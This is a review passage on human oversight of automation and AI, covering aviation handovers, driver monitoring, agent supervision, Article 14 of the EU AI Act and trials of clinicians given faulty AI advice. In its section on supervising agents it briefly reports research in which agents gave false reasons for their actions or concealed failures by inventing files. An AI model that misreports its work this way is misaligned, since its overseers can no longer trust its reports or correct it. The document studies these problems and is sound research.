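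*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) also reviewed tests of a leading transparency model developed for military work. The model defines levels of information that a machine should give its operator, based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Performance and trust sometimes improved as the model predicts, but the effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. Designers also interpreted the levels differently, so the experiments did not all test the same thing.

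The timing of the information may matter. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. Participants followed its advice more, and performed better, when the instructions explained beforehand which features of the situation it used. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more transparency made people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose the amount was no better than a fixed setting.

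More information also takes more attention. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe mention a 2009 nuclear-simulator experiment in which transparent displays overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They give electronic stability control in cars as an example of automation that is better left invisible. It corrects a skid before the driver could use an explanation, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A supervisor needs to see what the automation is doing when there is time to act on the information and something useful to do.

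Designers have made less progress on showing what the automation will do next. Woods wants displays that show the upcoming actions of several automatic systems alongside other events. Custom examples exist, but he says there are no tools yet for building such displays on a large scale.

### Monitoring the driver

In a partly automated car, the driver has to watch the road while the car steers and controls its speed. A camera aimed at the driver's eyes or a sensor in the steering wheel can monitor attention, and the car can sound a reminder when it lapses. Such a system could have detected that the Uber operator in Tempe was watching a video.

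Reminders to pay attention are less effective when a driver is looking at the road but expects the car to cope. In test-track experiments reported in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars asked 76 drivers to supervise a very reliable automated car, which eventually failed to avoid an obstacle in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, although some had received explicit instructions about the car's limits. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people who watch a process passively are less ready to control it.

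The equipment is fairly cheap, but drivers may find frequent reminders annoying, so manufacturers have a reason to make the reminders lenient. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

### Warning before a handover

If an autopilot compensates for a growing problem until it reaches its limit and then disconnects, the pilot has to take over when the problem is already severe. In *Resilient Flight Control*, Farjadian, Thomsen and colleagues (2021) designed an alternative in which the autopilot shows how much control it has left and the pilot helps it before it runs out. The idea comes from work by Woods, one of the designers, on how systems stretch near their limits.

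The design measures "capacity for maneuver", the share of a control surface's movement that the autopilot has not yet used:

**remaining capacity = 1 – (movement in use ÷ maximum movement)**

Suppose an aircraft's elevator can move 20 degrees, and the autopilot is already using 19 to hold the nose up. Its remaining capacity is 5%, although the flight may look perfectly normal. The design treats the last part of the range, here the last quarter, as a buffer. When the autopilot wants to enter the buffer, a setting called μ (mu), which the pilot controls, holds it back:

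**movement used = (movement wanted + μ × start of buffer) ÷ (1 + μ)**

The buffer in this example starts at 15 degrees. If μ is 0, the elevator moves the full 19 degrees. If μ is 1, it moves (19 + 15) ÷ 2 = 17 degrees and the remaining capacity rises to 15%. If μ is 3, it moves 16 degrees and 20% remains. The aircraft follows its commands less closely, for example by climbing more slowly than the pilot asked, but it can still respond if something else goes wrong. The pilot decides how much performance to give up while the autopilot keeps flying.

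Farjadian and colleagues tested the design only in computer simulations of an F-16 fighter. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tried two versions with people, using a laptop and a joystick. The first was a complete takeover. Fifteen people, only one of them a pilot, took over from an autopilot after a severe fault suddenly changed how the aircraft responded. A sound told them when to take over, at one of three times:

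| Alert | Seconds after the fault | Average tracking error | Rise in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 354 | 82 |
| Triggered by changing capacity | 1.1 | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 | 383 | 216 |

The autopilot alone had an average error of 478. Eraslan and colleagues concluded that remaining capacity is a good trigger for a takeover, because error rose least with that trigger. But they measured the rise by comparing the ten seconds before the fault with the ten seconds after it. People who got the late alert took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so their figure mostly reflects a failing autopilot, not a rough handover. The immediate and capacity-based alerts also led to almost the same average error. When three people tried a milder fault, the timing of the alert made little difference to the rise in error. The results support avoiding a late alert, but they don't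 show much advantage for the capacity-based one. Participants heard only a sound, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing the capacity fall would have prepared them.

The second version was closer to Farjadian's design. Ten of the same people watched the remaining capacity on a screen and set μ with a lever while the autopilot flew a simulated F-16 through two severe failures of its controls. The participants and autopilot together followed the commands more closely, and kept more capacity in reserve, than three kinds of autopilot did alone. But the experimenters had taught participants suitable settings, and a coloured line showed how severe each failure was. No autopilot in the comparison used the same information to choose μ, so we cannot tell from it whether a person was needed.

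A capacity signal suits problems that gradually use up the available control, such as ice building up on a wing. It would probably not have helped the crews of Air France 447 or the two 737 MAXs that crashed, whose trouble began with false sensor readings. Disagreement between sensors would have been the useful early sign in these cases.

### Why remedies go unused

Displays of component-level automation have the best evidence of these remedies, because they helped licensed crews in a realistic simulator. Casner's study also involved professionals, but it measured weaknesses in their skills and did not try to correct them. Manual periods, failure training and capacity-based handovers have support from small or simplified experiments, and Woods's displays of future actions are still largely a proposal. A company may reasonably hesitate to pay for one of these remedies, since the evidence is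 not settled.

Companies also leave out safeguards whose value is clear. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to fly like earlier 737s partly because training pilots for a new aircraft is expensive. According to company minutes described by Skraaning and colleagues and later released to the US Congress, presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing system and, with the FAA's approval, removed it from the pilots' manual. Early designs included a light to show that MCAS had failed, but Boeing merged it with the older system's warning. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that designers may also have had a legitimate concern about giving pilots too many indicators. They cite an estimate that grounding the aircraft cost Boeing about $19 billion.

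The cost of a remedy is certain and immediate, but the benefit comes only if a rare failure occurs, and nobody may notice an accident that training or a better display prevented. A company that pays for extra training can lose business to one that does not. Regulators can remove this disadvantage by setting the same requirement for everyone, but the requirement has to suit the skill it is meant to maintain. US rules let pilots go no more than six months without practice before they fly on instruments. The pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so a limit on inactivity would not have revealed the skills they had stopped using.

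## Which lessons should carry over to AI components

Most research on human supervisors has dealt with equipment that follows rules engineers wrote. An AI component learns its behaviour from data, and an AI agent built around one can work through many steps with little direction. Findings about autopilots and control rooms should carry over to any machine a person supervises if they depend on human attention, memory and skill. They may not apply to AI if they assume a fixed specification, a slow-changing design or a trained operator, which AI systems often lack.

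### Limits that belong to the supervisor

Mica Endsley, who studied the out-of-the-loop problem in the 1990s, argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings apply equally to AI, because the supervisor's job is the same however the automated behaviour is produced. She had earlier described an "automation conundrum", in which the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when necessary.

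The experiments on complacency support her, because complacency arises when people have other work to do and the machine usually works, and neither condition depends on how the machine produces its answers. Many AI systems also seem to fall in the middle range of reliability that Wiener and Curry thought most dangerous, much less reliable than an autopilot but reliable enough that checking them soon feels like a waste of time.

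Loss of practice may be a bigger problem with AI than it was in the cockpit. AI systems mostly take over mental work such as reading, diagnosing and drafting, and Casner's pilots had more trouble with mental work than with handling the aircraft. People who start a career with such a system may never learn to do the work without it, as Bainbridge feared for later generations of plant operators. Endsley noted in 2023 that there had been relatively little research on how AI affects people's skills.

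Handovers can also come late. An agent that works alone for an hour and then needs a decision leaves its user in much the same position as a plant operator who takes over without first getting a feel for the process. Endsley wanted designers to give people time to rebuild their situation awareness.

Supervisors cannot be expected to notice when they have lost track of what is happening. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own ratings of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both could be true, because drivers have more time to look around but may spend it thinking about something else. Drivers who feel well informed also have little reason to look more carefully.

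### Behaviour without a specification

Engineers who build a conventional controller can usually list the conditions it should handle and say what it will do in each. MCAS behaved disastrously, but it followed its programming, and an engineer with the documents could have predicted its response to a false sensor reading. Endsley points out that a learned system has no distinct rules to inspect, and that even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it relies on. This worsens Bainbridge's problem of checking the computer, because even an expert with plenty of time may be unable to check an AI component's reasoning, though they may still be able to check the result.

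Brittleness is also harder to anticipate. A system may perform poorly on cases that differ from its training data, but nobody can give users a complete list of such cases, so they have to work out the system's limits from experience. Endsley cites research in which people formed highly inaccurate ideas of how an AI system worked and were slow to give them up, even when given explanations.

Updates can make that experience outdated. Even small differences between versions of flight software caused pilots trouble, and the supplier of an AI system may replace the underlying model several times a year. A new version can be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. Endsley wanted companies to test each change with users before releasing it and to provide refresher training. This would be expensive for a product that changes every few months, but without it a supervisor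 may be watching for the previous version's mistakes.

People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other evidence. Endsley argued that a chatbot hides these cues by blending material from many sources and presenting it all in the same confident tone. This is another reason errors in fluent language are difficult to spot. The crew of Air France 447 at least knew that something was wrong when their airspeed readings disagreed, but a false sentence in a report can look exactly like the true sentences around it. Endsley cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80% of 100 topics known for misinformation. The figure is too old to describe current systems, but a lower error rate would not make the remaining errors easier to spot.

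Endsley also argued that AI was still not very intelligent, because it recognised patterns without understanding causes. She was describing the systems of early 2023, and this is now the most dated part of her article. Her other four ironies concern how hard it is to understand a system, compensate for its faults, detect its biases and judge its reliability. She expected these problems to grow as AI became more capable, so progress since 2023 does not refute her. That progress may still outweigh the problems in uses where the machine now fails much less often.

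### Supervising agents

A person supervising an autopilot can follow a flight by watching a few quantities, such as altitude, speed and heading. An AI agent may search files, write code, send messages and revise its plan, and its supervisor has to understand each step to know whether it matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce such output faster than people can meaningfully review it.

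Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour's work would take 200 minutes, or ten hours for three such agents. In practice, the supervisor has to check a sample, read a summary or leave some of the checking to another program.

Letting an agent summarize its own actions is risky. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or concealed a failure by inventing a file or substituting a different source. Older automation often failed to report its difficulties, but it did not produce plausible false accounts of them. Observability therefore matters at least as much for agents, and it must be based on a record of actions that the agent cannot rewrite.

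Mitchell and colleagues suggest that programs called "guardian agents" could watch for signs that a person's oversight is weakening. But protective devices can mislead people, as some did in the aviation cases that Rayo and colleagues re-analysed. Two agents built on the same model may also miss the same problems.

Woods discussed the coordination problem in his December 2025 talk on AI agents. He expects agents to misbehave as people give them more authority, and argues that the consequences will be larger when the agents are more capable. He still worries most about the literal-minded machine, whose mistakes can spread when many people and programs depend on each other. He pointed to the Amazon cloud failure of 20 October 2025, which disrupted many apparently unrelated services, and to outages at Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare soon afterwards.

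Woods's main evidence comes from aviation and from those outages, which illustrate how trouble spreads through connected software. His argument about agents is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, since agents also work through connected software. He wants the displays and early signals he had already proposed for aircraft, along with better support for people who have to reconfigure a group of agents as conditions change. He argues that developers should test the whole group by disrupting work in progress and observing whether people and agents can coordinate again, since testing each agent alone would miss failures of coordination.

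The people who supervise agents are often less prepared than pilots. Airlines select and train their crews, and pilots know that monitoring is part of the job. The user of an agent usually wants a task done, but also has to approve its steps, judge their safety and foresee their effects. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experts rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

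### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge did on loss of practice, and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who delegate to agents spend less time looking for evidence and considering alternatives, so they become worse at both the task and the judgement needed to supervise it. They add that this could affect the agents too:

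1. A tired or disengaged user approves an agent's plans without examining them.
2. The developer counts those approvals as successes and uses them to train the next version.
3. Training favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim.
4. Users examine this smoother output even less.

The claim about skill is plausible but only partly tested. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise agents for months. Other evidence comes from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and it requires a developer who treats approval as proof of quality. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which would weaken the loop as they describe it but also leave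 less room for people to correct the system.

They propose a long list of remedies for developers and employers to combine:

- **Independent judgement.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or choose whether to see it at all.
- **Fewer approvals.** The agent works freely within set limits, software checks whatever needs no human judgement, and the user reviews related changes together.
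- **Checks on the reviewer.** The employer plants known errors, called canaries, and sees whether the reviewer catches them. It can also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- **Practice and rest.** Users regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs.
- **Suitable incentives.** The reviewer does not benefit personally from approving the work, and the employer does not set output targets that discourage careful checking.

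Older research gives some support to regular manual work. To identify people who monitor poorly, an employer would need planted faults such as canaries. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. For example, a reviewer judged on time spent could leave the page open. Users may also dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

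One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. Experience with older automation partly supports both sides. Anaesthetists adapted to an awkward monitor, but complacency affects experts as well as novices. People may therefore become quicker and more comfortable with agents without getting better at catching the agents' mistakes.

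Mitchell and colleagues are also skeptical of the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They accept that tools will help, but doubt that an explanation will do much for someone too tired to read it. They reject the view that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, because that view depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

### What may be easier with AI

Bainbridge's most difficult cases were processes that cannot be paused, but an agent editing a document can usually stop for an hour or a week. This removes the time pressure under which many of the supervisors in the accident reports failed. The point applies less to AI that drives a car or controls a machine.

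Users can often undo an agent's work as well. For example, an agent can make its changes in a copy, which the user compares with the original before accepting it. Designers should require approval before permanent actions, such as sending money or revealing private data, and let the agent proceed more freely with the rest. But users can undo a mistake only if someone notices it, and the pipeline operators in Edmonton misread their leak despite having plenty of time.

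In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's interview *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley makes a similar distinction between uses of AI. She says a poor film recommendation does little harm, but safety-critical industries need thorough tests of how people and the technology work together.

Users can also ask an AI agent in ordinary language what it is doing, and redirect it without knowing which of several modes to select. Pilots had to work out from mode labels what the automation was doing. An agent's answers may be wrong, so the user needs to check important ones against the record of what it did.

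Running the system again with one detail changed is often more informative. If a program rejects a loan application, a reviewer can resubmit it with a different address and see whether the decision changes. A company can also test a system and its reviewers together on thousands of past cases with known answers. Accident investigators rarely have such an opportunity, and airlines could not have rehearsed most of the failures that surprised their crews.

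Some systems can also choose a better moment to involve a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that has a stated probability of containing the correct one. The machine goes ahead if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This directs people's attention to uncertain cases, but it will not catch a mistake when the only answer in the set is wrong, and the stated probability may not hold if new cases differ from those used to calibrate the method.

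### When intervention makes results worse

A person who overrules a machine may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews research on people who work with predictive algorithms, such as judges who receive a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Green concluded that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. An algorithm's advice can make their predictions more accurate, but departing from it typically makes the results worse.

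Whether intervention helps depends on how often each kind of change occurs:

**net errors removed = wrong results corrected – correct results spoiled**

The more reliable a system is, the smaller the share of its correct decisions a reviewer can wrongly change and still reduce total errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but also changes 2% of the 980 correct decisions removes ten errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30. To reduce the total, this reviewer would have to change fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. If the system made only one error in 1,000, the limit would be about 0.05%.

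The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A reviewer who delays 20 legitimate payments may still be worth having if the ten errors would have emptied customers' accounts. Pausing a system also differs from replacing its decision, since a needless pause may waste only a few minutes. Green's evidence mostly concerns people who make or change a single prediction, so it is weaker evidence against letting people stop an agent.

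His own evidence also includes exceptions. In one study, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues cite this study, among others, in calling the overall evidence mixed. Governments may want human discretion for reasons besides accuracy, such as letting officials consider circumstances the algorithm ignores. But a law requiring a person to be present does not ensure that the person improves the decision.

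### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Green surveyed 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automatic means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argued that an agency can satisfy the first kind by adding someone who approves everything. The other two kinds require more, but in his view they still depend on abilities that people have not shown. Worse, such rules can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to junior staff.

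The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when Green was writing, makes oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation is important because a second crew member helped so little in Skitka's experiments.

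Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them without changing the wording of *Article 14*. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, they will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. Machinery will have similar requirements under its own rules.

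The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards, which are supposed to show companies how to comply. It also softens a separate duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of Article 14 with their own account of effective oversight, which has four conditions:

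- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This helps with the problem Elish described by giving a reason not to blame an operator who lacked the necessary knowledge or control. They also count oversight as ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, which makes whoever designed the job partly responsible for the operator's inattention.

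Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate for the system. Cases from older automation show how each can go wrong:

| Article 14 requirement | Related condition | Example of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access | Experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the automation that they did not know about |
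| Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Skitka's participants knew the aid could be wrong but followed 65% of its wrong instructions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | One faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 produced alerts that looked like several problems |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Causal power, self-control | MCAS started again after the pilots had corrected it |
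| Stop the system in a safe state | Causal power, self-control | The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor but could not move the stabiliser by hand |

Sterz and colleagues found that the list covers much of their account, but unevenly. It specifies a stop button but also uses the phrase "properly understand", which could mean almost anything. It names automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases, and it mentions the system's output but not its input. It also includes little about the overseer's intentions, although a manager with a hiring target may be reluctant to question a program that supplies candidates quickly. Another part of the Act requires the organisation using the system to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

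Neither the Act nor the four conditions establish how much oversight is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for effective oversight as a continuing problem and compliance testing as likely to be complex.

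Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. A government agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after public review and approval. This process would be slow, and Green designed it for governments rather than someone using an agent at work. But a company could apply the same principle on a smaller scale by giving reviewers a realistic mix of correct and incorrect results, then counting the errors they catch and the correct results they change.

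## Controlled studies of people checking AI output

Most experiments that test reviewers on a known mix of right and wrong AI output come from medicine, where specialists can usually agree on the right answer to a case. Physicians or nurses assess patients with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and researchers compare their work with the work of people who had no advice or better advice. A complete experiment would also report how well the AI does alone, because a human check adds safety only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI, but few studies report results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

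### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Resilience engineers ran one of the largest of these experiments themselves. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published it in June 2025, and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each of whom assessed ten past intensive-care cases. Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked under four conditions:

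- no help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data on the display
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. The researchers scored the participants on how well their ratings separated patients who went on to have an emergency from those who did not. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

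The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures a gap. If nurses without AI report an average concern of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, the gap is 3 points. A fall of 100% reduces it to zero, and a fall of 120% reduces it to –0.6, meaning the nurses are slightly more concerned about the other patients.

Nurses and the algorithm had different strengths, and neither was better in all cases, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The usual hope for human oversight is that such differences let people and machines cover for each other's mistakes. But misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly, often in cases they found easy without AI.

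Woods summed up one result in his slides as "AI explanation did not improve joint performance." The published accounts largely support him. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away". However, annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, so participants did not simply ignore them. The annotations only pointed to data, and the experiment did not test whether nurses would have responded differently to reasons given in words. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that explanations did not consistently offset the effects of poor AI.

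Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Morey and his colleagues concluded that the prediction changed how people thought about the patient. They did not think participants had been lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the computer. The participants' deference resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, although nurses may not have read the data on the screen.

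The percentages describe the algorithm at its best and worst, so they do not show whether a hospital would gain or lose by using it, which depends on how often each kind of prediction occurs. Morey and colleagues designed the experiment this way because an average can hide rare but severe failures. They want developers to test people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and poorly. Such tests are slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and most of the group's earlier ones had only 20 to 30 participants. The nurse study was much larger, but only 12 of its participants were licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff.

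### Physicians and radiologists given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. They randomised the order of the cases so that physicians could not spot a pattern, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*

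Examiners scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician belonged to. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with faulty advice.

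These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in the other three would be about 28 points. The loss may have been larger still among people who read the faulty advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Because everyone in the trial had access to AI, the trial cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Everyone had also taken the course, so the trial cannot show that the course was useless. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, included an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct advice raised the odds of a right decision about tenfold, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

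Specialists who read images can be just as vulnerable. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The experimenters chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

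| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column weights the first two by the experiment's mix of 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. By this estimate, the less experienced radiologists did worse than the supposed machine, and the most experienced did about as well. This gives some support to using senior staff as reviewers, but even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

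*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 observations, but it improved in more. Only 12 of the 32 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is one in ten of the wrong predictions. The total harm was small mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, but these pathologists also seem to have resisted bad advice better than the radiologists in Dratsch's study. The researchers did not plant the errors in this trial, though, and some may have been obvious from the slide.

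### Average accuracy and accuracy when the AI is wrong

AI advice can improve people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 dermatology physicians, provides enough detail to work out both effects. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw a response from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They could then keep or change their answer.

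Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report also make it possible to separate the questions CORA answered correctly from the ones it got wrong:

| Correct decisions | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) | All (736) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians with CORA | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) | 608 (82.6%) |
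| CORA alone | 644 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 644 (87.5%) |

With CORA's help, physicians made 104 more correct decisions on cases where it was right and 17 fewer on cases where it was wrong. The average rose because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the comparison. A clinic that already employs the physicians would compare the first two rows and conclude that CORA helps them. If the clinic instead wants physicians to make CORA safer, it would compare the last two rows. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but changed 67 of its 644 correct answers to wrong ones, so together they made 36 more errors than CORA alone. The 31 corrections could still outweigh the 67 new errors if the corrected errors were much more dangerous, but a multiple-choice score doesn't measure how dangerous an error is.

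The middle column also shows that the physicians were not an independent barrier against CORA's errors. Of the 92 cases CORA got wrong, they had answered 48 correctly before seeing its response, but they kept the right answer in only 31 of those.

Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source CORA cited supported its answer. Their judgments were a useful clue to whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time if most of them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases in which they saw support for CORA's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 in which they saw none.

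These numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned physicians to see convincing citations. A physician already inclined to believe CORA might have judged its sources generously, despite instructions to assess them separately. Even so, the physicians had the sources in front of them and had to rate each one, so requiring reviewers to look at the citations would not have prevented these errors.

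### Does the pair beat the machine?

Other trials have also had difficulty showing that a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial from 2024, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. When the researchers used the model, GPT-4, without a physician, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources. Physicians who had copied the model's answers should have done much better, so complacency cannot explain this result. The physicians in the trial may have asked the model poor questions or rejected good advice.

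*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials. In one, published in 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The other, from 2026, compared getting the AI's opinion first with getting it second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone. These results do not show that physicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, and a trial of ordinary size can miss a small advantage.

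An experiment with recruiters supports the concern that people check a machine less as it improves. According to Harvard D3, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters either a better or a worse AI to help them assess job applications. Those with the worse AI could see that it was imperfect. They spent more time on each application, verified the AI's claims and learned its weaknesses. Those with the better AI worked faster and delegated more.

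The company should not necessarily have chosen the worse AI. Collins, in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but that recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. He concluded that recruiters should be left out of simple prediction tasks like this one. His calculation assumes that Dell'Acqua used a particular statistical model, so the figures are approximate. The two accounts are compatible, because a recruiter can spend little time checking and still overrule the AI when it is right.

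These results suggest that human review is weakest on questions that have one right answer, when the AI usually gets them right and the reviewer knows nothing extra about them.

### Testing countermeasures

One way to protect a person's judgement is to ask for it before showing the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research as background to a study of AI code auditors, reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda's study always answered first, and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA's answer differed. Deciding first also takes time that the AI might have saved. However, it leaves a record of the person's initial judgement, which Chanda and colleagues needed to count the correct answers that physicians abandoned.

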